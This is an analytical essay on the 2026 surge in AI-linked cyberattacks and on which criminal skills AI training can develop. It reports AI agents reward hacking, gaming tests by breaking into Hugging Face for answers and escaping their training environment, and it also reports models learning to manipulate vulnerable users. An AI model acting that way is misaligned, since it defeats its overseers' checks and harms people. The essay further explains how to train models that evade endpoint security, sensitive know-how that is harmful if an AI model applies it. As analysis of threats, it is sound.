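According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches reportedly involved AI. There may have been fewer intrusions than reports, because one intrusion at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file a report.

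Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about their October caseloads. Most reported large increases, many between 30% and 100% (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

| Firm | Cases in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | more than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | up 72% on October 2025 |
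| LevelBlue | up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | up 41% on October 2025, with severe cases level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | level with October 2025 |

Two other firms reported bigger jumps in requests for help. GuidePoint Security's regular customers called for its investigators five times as often, and Wiz had three times as many requests to look into suspected breaches. Once firms are full, requests rise faster than the number of victims, because a victim turned away by one firm calls another. For example, if the number of victims rises from 100 to 150 and each has to call three firms instead of one to get help, calls rise from 100 to 450.

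Counts of accepted cases, by contrast, can understate growth in demand, because a firm cannot accept more cases than its staff can handle. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away from January to June. Demand may therefore have grown by more than its tripled caseload suggests.

The firms counted break-ins, but most did not say how many involved AI. The link to AI comes from experts consulted by Reuters, who think freely available agents have made hackers much more effective. The timing and the NCSC's statement are consistent with that view. But counts stayed flat at Sophos and Huntress, so the surge did not reach every firm's customers, and Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, doubted that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Rapid7 saw many more minor intrusions but no more severe ones. This could mean that novices are breaking in but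 failing to go further, or that established gangs are breaking in widely and following up only on the most valuable victims. It is unclear which is right, because none of these sources identifies the attackers.

### "We are too busy currently"

One story from the Reuters survey suggests that a gang's capacity to deal with victims can limit it. When an American company decided to pay a ransom, the criminals replied, according to Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal: "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." They promised to return when they had capacity.

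If the story is accurate, this gang was breaking into companies faster than it could deal with them, as the slowest-stage calculation predicts when only the early stages speed up. Software can answer many victims at once, so the story also suggests that the gang had not given an AI agent the job of handling victims, or did not trust one with it.

But the story does not show that bargaining caused the delay, because the victim had already agreed to pay. The gang still had to provide payment instructions, confirm that the money had arrived, perhaps supply a key, and then launder the proceeds, and any of these steps could have been slow. The message could also have been a tactic, since a victim who has agreed to pay and hears nothing may become desperate enough to accept a higher price.

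It is also a single case, and Sygnia had turned this company away, so Segal was probably repeating what the victim said. A staff shortage can be temporary, because a gang with more paying victims than it can serve has a reason to hire or automate and the money to do it. Firms that negotiate for victims could test for a real bottleneck by comparing how long gangs took to reply before and after September. Slower replies across many gangs would be much better evidence than one apologetic message.

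### What "linked to AI" can mean

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a far more dramatic figure. The number comes from an annual survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that manage employees' logins.

The headline refers to 84% of attacks, but the article's first sentence refers to 84% of surveyed victims. These are different, because Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* also found that attackers had targeted 69% of respondents more than once in a year. Suppose that every victim suffered three attacks and that each attack independently had a 46% chance of involving AI. The share of victims with at least one AI attack would then be

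1 − 0.54^3 ≈ 84%

The word "linked" is just as loose. Semperis describes the attacks as having "weaponized AI in some way", which could cover anything from using a chatbot to polish an email to having an agent run the whole intrusion. Semperis also found that 40% of respondents had suffered an AI-based attack, and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. These add up to the headline figure of 84%, which may be their sum. If so, more than half of it consists of attacks *on* AI, which a criminal could carry out without using AI.

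Victims can seldom tell how an attacker wrote an email or a program. In another survey by a security company, Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said that AI had made the attack more effective, but they had no version of the same attack without AI to compare it with. CIO Dive mentions an IBM report that put the share of breaches involving AI at 16%. That report covered breaches of all kinds, so it does not directly contradict the surveys, but the gap shows how much such figures depend on definitions.

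Victims can say whether they paid a ransom, so that question offers a check on such surveys. In Semperis's survey 59% of organisations paid, and in Proofpoint's 54% did, about twice the 28% that Chainalysis reported for 2025. The surveys and Chainalysis evidently cover different groups of victims. If the surveys' respondents are that unusual in whether they paid, their answers about AI may not represent other victims either.

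Security companies' own counts are not much easier to interpret. CrowdStrike warned in February 2026 that attacks using AI had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). Some of that increase could come from analysts getting better at recognising AI, or looking for it more often.

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, explains its method in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026). The index covers scams, hacking, ransomware and the drug trade. It scores each on how common AI is, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced its use is. TRM's experts estimate what it cannot measure. The index rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, or roughly 39% a year.

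Two of those three scores can rise without AI becoming any more common. Suppose AI is involved in very few crimes of some type, so the score for how common it is stays at 5 in both years. If a handful of well-publicised cases raise the score for stages from 40 to 80 and the score for sophistication from 20 to 80, the average of the three rises from about 22 to 55. The index reasonably summarises what some criminals have done with AI, but it does not mean that 54% of crime involves AI or that adoption has doubled.

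TRM reports that mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but it attributes only about half of that growth to scammers. The rest comes from victims who had asked a chatbot whether somebody was cheating them. TRM also found that 17% of cryptocurrency scams with active websites claim to sell AI, such as a trading robot, though a fraudster can make that claim without having any AI.

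TRM's observations of cash-out are more informative than the index. It has not found criminals using AI to move ransoms between cryptocurrency addresses, which ordinary software can already do. It places the bottleneck where criminals exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, a step that involves identity checks and money mules. Criminals have started to use AI there, buying forged identity documents and synthetic video to get past the checks, so an offender no longer always needs a real person's help to open an account. TRM does not say how often the forgeries succeed, and exchanges now use AI to detect them.

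### Why the forums and the surge look so different

The simplest explanation is that the forum threads predate the surge. The last thread began on 10 December 2025, and the surge started around September 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came out in between, and cheaper models improved. Hughes and colleagues wrote that a major innovation might change the situation in 2026. Ransomware gangs claimed 1,988 attacks from April to June 2026, 5.7% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026). If these claims roughly reflect the number of attacks, the surge had not begun by the end of June, though attackers were already using AI more widely.

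The study also misses many of the criminals who matter most, because it covers forums that anyone can join, not private groups or professional gangs. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes one attacker who used AI agents to test ways around security software much faster than a human developer could. Such a skilled attacker has little to gain by explaining the method to beginners on an open forum.

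Open-weight models are the third part of the explanation. In 2025, forum members found them slow and weak, so companies' safeguards on the better models still held people back. Sophos judges that by 2026 open-weight models had become good enough to take over engineering work, while the cost of running models had fallen. Criminals can also get round the safeguards by buying resold chatbot accounts. Hughes and colleagues had already found a lively trade in these accounts, and the NCSC listed resold access among the causes of the surge.

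Schneier thinks that open models, especially several working together, are already as good as the leading companies' models. He is probably overstating this, but a gang doesn't need the best model to attack a company that has left a password exposed. The NCSC said that basic precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, which suggests that the models only had to be good enough to get past weak defences.

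Criminal businesses, like lawful ones, are also slow to change. Hughes and colleagues note that a new technology usually takes years to fit into existing work, and that criminals have no investors to pay for failed experiments. A gang with a reliable supply of stolen passwords may see little reason to rebuild its methods around AI. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) summarises a global report which found that exploited flaws caused only 18% of ransomware attacks, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier, while malicious emails and phishing caused half. Ransomware gangs were therefore relying less on flaws, whatever AI had done to help find them. Verizon's figures for breaches in general, mentioned earlier, suggest the opposite, so this may be true only of ransomware.

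Changes credited to AI can also have other causes. The number of active ransomware groups rose by 21% in 2025, and TRM suggests that AI tools may be the reason. Despite its title, ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* gives more weight to services that rent out complete ransomware operations for newcomers to run under their own brand. Unlike a chatbot, these services supply the infrastructure that newcomers lack.

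These explanations are fairly compatible. The forum study is good evidence that AI had not transformed low-level cybercrime by the end of 2025, and the surge is good evidence that something changed afterwards. The NCSC's account implies that the change was mostly in the speed and price of familiar attacks. It is still unclear whether novices or experienced criminals are responsible. A new sample from the same forums, starting in September 2026, would help to answer that question.

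### More attacks, but not always more money

Criminals' earnings do not necessarily rise with the number of break-ins. Ransomware gangs' income per claimed attack fell by between a third and two fifths in 2025, according to the Chainalysis figures given earlier. TRM also found that total ransom payments were flat or down that year. *AI-Powered Ransomware* (DeGrazia, 2026) cites figures from the negotiation firm Coveware showing that victims who do pay still pay a lot.

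Cryptocurrency thefts show the same split. TRM counted 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 83 in the first half of 2025. It attributes about $600 million of the 2026 losses, or 61%, to North Korea, which puts the total at about $1 billion. The Bybit theft alone took $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. So the number of hacks more than doubled while the amount stolen fell by at least a third.

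In the first half of 2026, about eight hacks, or 4% of the total, accounted for 75% of the losses, averaging roughly $90 million each. The other 193 averaged about $1.3 million. TRM thinks AI has helped more people find and copy known flaws in cryptocurrency programs, which would mostly add small thefts. The two largest thefts of the half-year, both in April, began with social engineering, and TRM has seen no sign that AI wrote the exploit code used in the year's biggest thefts.

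Fraud is the clearest case in which losses grew. Losses to romance-baiting scams that victims reported to the FBI rose 24%, from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2025. These scams depend on long conversations, which AI handles well, but the figures do not show how much of the increase came from AI. TRM also says that reported losses to AI scams grew about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warns that this reflects a tiny starting figure and one report of a very large loss.

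Victims' losses can rise without criminals earning more. The average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, excluding any ransom, rose by 11% to $1.7 million, according to SecureWorld. If a company refuses to pay, the gang gets nothing, but the company still has to rebuild its systems and make up for lost sales. If gangs launched many more attacks but were too busy to collect the ransoms, they would do a great deal of damage for very little profit.

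Ransom totals for the autumn will come too late to settle the matter this year, but cryptocurrency losses have already jumped. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6 billion from the exchange Binance, about six times what all cryptocurrency thieves took in the first half of the year. Reuters mentions the theft alongside breaches that people attribute to AI, but doesn't say what part AI played.

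## What current training develops and what it leaves out

Most of the attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 were familiar break-ins, done faster and more cheaply. Breaking in is also the part of a cybercrime that developers can most easily train a model to do, because software can check whether it worked.

### How a model learns to find a flaw

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automated check determines which attempts the model should learn from. To train a model to find flaws, developers might give it a practice program with a planted flaw and ask it to make the program reveal a secret string.

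They run, say, 100 copies of the model on the task. The copies take different approaches because a language model chooses its words partly at random. One may read the code from the top, while another sends the program strange inputs to see what breaks.

A checking program compares each copy's answer with the secret string and awards 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. If 4 copies succeed, the average reward is 0.04. A common method scores each attempt against that average:

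score = reward − average reward

The 4 successes each score 0.96 and the 96 failures each score −0.04. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures slightly less likely. The developers repeat this with thousands of other programs and flaws.

Nobody has to explain to the model why an attempt worked. A successful attempt may contain 200 commands, of which only 5 mattered, and training gives all 200 the same credit. But useless commands appear in failures about as often as in successes, so over many tasks their credit roughly cancels out.

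When every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a task only once in 1,000 tries, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing any success. Success is even less likely in long operations. A model with a 50% chance of getting through each of eight stages completes all eight only 0.4% of the time (0.5^8). On a practice network, developers can give partial credit for each machine the model takes over, but it is harder to decide what should earn partial credit halfway through a ransom negotiation.

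A model also learns whatever passes the check, even if the developers intended something else. Zhuo and colleagues warn that agents in a badly built practice environment may exploit its flaws instead of solving the task. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers.

### Four conditions for easy training

A skill is therefore easiest to train when it meets four conditions:

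1. A machine can check whether an attempt succeeded.
2. The result arrives quickly.
3. Attempts are cheap, and developers can reset everything after a failure.
4. The practice environment resembles the real one.

Fast feedback matters because each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced. A thousand rounds of 15 minutes take about ten days. If each round had to wait six weeks for a launderer to pay out, a thousand rounds would take 115 years, and running more copies at once would not shorten the wait.

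Cost matters because training uses so many attempts. A run with 10,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each (invented but plausible figures) makes 640,000 attempts, which would cost $640,000 at $1 each. Buying access to a real victim for every attempt, at the 2026 average price of $439, would cost about $281 million. Ransomware gangs would need 80 years to claim 640,000 attacks at their rate in the second quarter of 2026.

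A simulation avoids the long waits and the cost, but the model may learn habits that work only in the simulation. An attacker can often practise exploits on the same program that the victim runs, but has no copy of Norvale's finance director to practise on.

Making training more realistic can make it more dangerous. Saxe told ChinaTalk that developers are under pressure to make training tasks more like real work, which often means giving models more access to the outside world. OpenAI's models could download software packages, as programmers do, and Saxe thinks this is part of why they escaped.

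### Practising on simulated people

Developers can't copy people to train a model against, but they can partly get round this by having another model play the person. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret point values for the items, so a computer could score the deal. The programs learned, without being taught, to pretend to want an item they did not value and then give it up as a concession. The most aggressive version nearly always reached a deal with its simulated partner, but people walked away from it much more often.

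A ransomware gang could have the same problem. An agent trained on simulated managers might learn that stubbornness works, then drive real managers to restore their files from backups instead of paying the ransom.

Training with simulated users can also teach a model whom to manipulate. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. A fraudster would want the same selectivity, though real victims do not reveal their weaknesses as clearly as simulated ones.

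The best evidence that training can make models more persuasive is a 2025 study in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, at AISI and several universities, had chatbots discuss political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models specifically to persuade raised their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%. It also tended to make their claims less accurate, but a fraudster doesn't need accurate claims. The researchers could measure success quickly and cheaply with a survey at the end of each chat. A scam has no equivalent measure until the victim pays, and the study didn't require people to give up anything when they agreed with a chatbot.

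Developers can also train models on lawful tasks that no simple program can mark. In 2025 Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, described generating training conversations with simulated users of different personalities and using a model to mark the results against a checklist. He et al. used reinforcement learning against a simulated fraudster to make an agent harder to deceive. By late 2025, start-ups were building imitation shopping, email and office websites for agents to practise on. Using one model to mark another's work extends the first condition to many more skills, but the trained model may learn to score well without getting better at the task. For example, a model trained to negotiate may get high marks from a language model and still fail when negotiating with a frightened manager.

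Models can be trained fairly easily to evade security software. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank presented a small open-weight model trained with verifiable rewards to write malware. About 8% of its programs got past Microsoft's endpoint protection, and the training cost roughly $1,500. This kind of evasion meets all four conditions because the software gives quick, automatic and repeatable results, but hiding from an experienced analyst who notices that a clerk's account is active at 3 a.m. does not meet them all.

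The table applies the conditions to each competence. The four middle columns contain inferences, and the last column lists published training in the skill itself or a lawful version of it.

| Competence | Can a machine check it? | Quick result? | Cheap and resettable? | Realistic practice? | Published training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit discovery | yes | yes | yes | yes, often on the same program | yes, on practice tasks |
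| Movement through networks | yes | within hours | yes | fairly, on cyber ranges | some, mostly on smaller hacking tasks |
| Evasion | yes for software, partly for staff | yes for software | yes for software | good for software, poor for staff | yes, against endpoint protection |
| Deception | partly | minutes for a reply, weeks for a scam | only with simulated people | uncertain | yes, for political persuasion |
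| Negotiation | yes, if money is the only aim | minutes in a game, days or weeks in a crime | only in games | poor | yes, in simple bargaining games |
| Logistics | partly | fast in a simulation | yes in a simulation | fair for software, poor for suppliers | yes, in office and customer-service tasks |
| Operational security | hardly | often years | no | poor | no well-known example |
| Cash-out | yes, from the money received | days to months | no | poor | no well-known example |

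Operational security is the hardest to train because success means nothing happens. A computer can confirm that a model found a secret string, but it cannot confirm that investigators will never connect two accounts. A developer could simulate an investigator, and the model would then learn to avoid the traces the simulated one looks for. Success at cash-out is easy to measure by the money received. But each failed attempt may use up an account or a contact, and outsiders have no accurate copy of a bank's fraud controls to practise on.

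The last column leaves out private work. Gangs and intelligence agencies don't normally publish their training methods, and AI companies publish only part of theirs. The last two rows are therefore better evidence of what is hard to train than of what nobody has tried.

### Skills that carry over from lawful work

A model can be good at a crime without having been trained on it. Zhuo and colleagues note that finding and exploiting flaws resembles ordinary software development. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said that it had not specifically trained the model to write exploits, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

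If this holds for other skills, lawful training already supplies much of what an offender needs. A model that can maintain a company's servers knows where the backups are likely to be. Sales and customer service involve reading people and answering objections, and debt collection is fairly close to bargaining over a ransom. Planning and bookkeeping are the same work in a gang as in a wholesaler. Developers also train agents to divide a project among themselves, which would help them attack many victims at once. Developers can't easily remove these skills without making the model worse at lawful work.

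Training on legitimate work carries over least to operational security and cash-out, because honest businesses don't have to hide. Security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, practise evasion, and fraud analysts know how laundering schemes are discovered. A model trained on such work would learn some of what a criminal needs to know, but much less about keeping a launderer's trust.

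Training for lawful work can also teach a model habits that work against a criminal. Developers reward models for explaining their code, and JadePuffer's explanatory comments helped Sysdig to recognise that a model was involved. Anthropic suspected that training for helpfulness made Claudius give away goods. An offender can counter some of these habits with instructions or further training, but only after noticing them.

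A simple calculation shows why strength in most areas may not be enough. Assume that a crime needs all eight competences, that an agent has a 95% chance of success at six of them and a 30% chance at operational security and at cash-out, and that the chances are independent:

0.95^6 × 0.3^2 ≈ 6.6%

If better lawful training raised the six strong competences to 99%, the total would rise only from 6.6% to 8.5%. Raising cash-out alone from 30% to 60% would double the total to 13.2%. These figures are invented and describe an agent working alone. A gang that already has a launderer can leave cash-out to that person and use the agent for the rest.

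### Longer tasks and messier ones

Models may become good enough at real work in general that the missing practice matters less. The main evidence on this comes from METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. They define length as the time that people with relevant expertise typically take. (AISI's cyber estimates, described earlier, use an 80% success rate instead.)

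*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

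The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as people differ from one another, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months.

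METR also tried tasks that computers can't grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that none was useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because each result depends on someone's judgement.

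These are research tasks, and designing a good test is not much like choosing a good victim. But as in parts of a crime, the model has no quick way to check whether it is on the right track. Many stages of a crime also take place in a messy environment, where information is incomplete, feedback is unclear, people react, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR tried to measure messiness by rating their longer tasks on 16 features, including whether a mistake was irreversible, whether the environment changed while the model worked, whether the model had to coordinate with others in real time, and whether an opponent could exploit a poor move. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. None of the tasks was very messy on this scale, and a ransom negotiation would have scored much higher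 than most of them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are less optimistic about AI's progress on open-ended work and see a "growing chasm" between how models perform on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their project gives agents long, messy assignments, and in its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers the agents wrote.

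Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a possible reason for such a gap. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas because a computer can check the answers, so work that is harder to check may not have sped up. A fourth measure, which tests models without outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, but Epoch AI warns that about a year of earlier data was too little to detect a change reliably.

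OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how well agents do the work that the company's own staff give them, also shows a gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from it that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Computers can often check programming work, so a lack of checks doesn't fully explain why agents find real work difficult. A large body of existing code and unstated requirements may be enough to make an agent fail.

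Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with what METR's trend would predict. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed for comparable models, and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The predictions are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability and are not METR measurements. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate however good the agents were.

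If both kinds of work improved equally fast, a 33-fold gap would put messy work only about 18 months behind, since it amounts to about five doublings (2^5 = 32) at 3.6 months each. The gap in hours would still widen, because a tenfold rise adds more to a long horizon than to a short one, so "growing chasm" can be true even at equal rates. Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly, which lengthens the lag. METR's early results on messiness suggest otherwise, but they come from less messy tasks. Agents would handle the people and money in cybercrime reliably within about two years if the rates are equal, but would remain unreliable for much longer if Naam is right.

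Narayanan argues in a separate post that people will hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work between the tasks. The case reports fit this fairly well. People chose the spying targets and approved the riskiest steps, while Claude carried out the steps in between. This division may not last, because people can learn to specify more of their work and models can learn to manage with vaguer instructions.

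### Teaching agents to hack on purpose

Whether skills transfer from lawful work matters less if somebody trains a model to attack. Zhuo and colleagues argued in February 2026 that defenders should do this themselves, so they can predict attacks and fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

Zhuo and colleagues compared hacking agents with programming agents, which at first followed fixed procedures written by experts and improved once researchers could train models in environments that graded their work. They thought most hacking agents were still at the earlier stage, in which systems "do not accumulate experience", and they called agents trained in security environments underexplored. But they considered cyber ranges well suited to reinforcement learning, since an exploit either triggers a flaw or does not, and they expected trained agents to find strategies that no person had documented.

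They also list obstacles. Detailed records of complex real attacks are scarce, partly because publishing them could do harm. Labelling malware and flaws takes experts a long time. Many models used specialist security tools poorly, and attackers' methods change faster than the data. Some of these obstacles have shrunk. Researchers have begun to generate artificial records of hacking attempts, which improved agents' results on several capture-the-flag tests. On Zero Energy, the Astra models built and repaired their own tools.

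Zhuo and colleagues propose that organisations control the trained attackers by testing each version, releasing it only to users cleared for its level of ability, and running it only in isolated ranges with records that nobody can secretly alter. Separate defensive models would learn from the attackers' discoveries. These controls would work only as long as nobody stole the attacking model, and states have lost control of cyber weapons before. The WannaCry worm spread using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier.

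Saxe expects states to train attackers too, by further training open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Saxe described to ChinaTalk a government spending $100 million to $1 billion on this, using ranges with simulated or real infrastructure such as power equipment. Saxe recalled that Stuxnet's developers had similarly tested it on actual centrifuges. Saxe thinks countries with weaker cyber programmes might gain the most, because they could use agents instead of training operators for a decade.

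A state could also buy the feedback on evasion that current training lacks. With $100 million, it could pay for a million hours of professional defenders' time at $100 an hour. If each practice attack took ten hours, the model would get 100,000 attempts against defenders who notice and react. No ordinary gang could afford that, although one might later steal the trained model or receive it from a friendly government.

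Most states hack to steal secrets or commit sabotage, so they have no reason to train a model in ransom negotiation or money laundering. North Korea is the exception because it needs the money. It also has records of its past thefts, including which transfers got through and which ones exchanges froze. There is no public evidence that it has trained a model on these records.

Gangs could do a cheaper version of this work. Avery's $1,500 is within almost any gang's budget, and Saxe told ChinaTalk that somebody could already run a model close to the best ones on equipment that fits in a bedroom. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Further training falls in between, depending on how much the gang wants to change the model.

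### What offenders can learn from real victims

Offenders could also learn from the crimes themselves. This practice environment would be perfectly realistic because the victims, banks and police are real, but it would not meet most of the other conditions.

Feedback from real victims is often missing or ambiguous. An unanswered email may have gone to spam, or the recipient may have found it suspicious or been on holiday. Each explanation calls for a different change, and the sender usually can't tell which is right. An unpaid ransom may have been too high, or the victim may have had good backups.

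Police sometimes deliberately make the feedback misleading. For about six months from July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the network of the ransomware gang Hive and used it to give more than 300 victims decryption keys. To the gang, these victims would have looked unwilling to pay. An agent trained on Hive's payment records might have learned to demand smaller ransoms, when the problem was Hive's operational security.

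Some feedback is also final. A gang whose members go to prison learns what its mistake was but has no chance to correct it. Gangs that haven't yet had this happen learn surprisingly little from their success. If each crime carries a 10% risk of arrest, the chance of committing 30 in a row without one is

0.9^30 ≈ 4%

A gang that has committed 30 crimes without being caught can rule out, with about 95% confidence, only a risk of being caught above 10% per crime. If it relied on that record, it could believe it was safe when it would probably be caught within the next year.

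Many agents that share their experience could do better. If they committed a thousand crimes without being caught, that would rule out a risk of being caught above about 0.3% per crime. When one agent lost an account or an intrusion, the others could adjust at once. Every other copy of the model could also learn from an arrest that ended one crew's career. Human criminals learn from one another too, but only what others are willing to tell them. OpenAI's agents passed tools and passwords to one another through written notes, without any change to their parameters. An operator could go further and train the model on the combined records of every attempt.

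Agents that share experience have more results to learn from, but they don't get them any sooner. If a thousand agents each wait six weeks for a payment, they will have a thousand results at the end, but by then banks may have changed the controls those results reflect. Defenders share experience too. Security companies use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others, and a firm that traces cryptocurrency can flag an address for many exchanges at once.

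Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If a thousand agents hide their servers the same way, their success shows only that no investigator has detected that method yet. Once one does, all the operations may fail together, before any agent can learn from another's failure. An operator could reduce this risk by making the agents work differently, but then each agent's experience would be less useful to the others.

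Someone would also have to hold the pooled experience. Rival gangs have little reason to share their best methods, so the holder would most likely be a large gang, a state, or a criminal service with many customers. Its training data would be a detailed record of thousands of crimes, including the accounts used and the victims contacted. An intruder could copy that record, as one did with the much smaller record LockBit kept.
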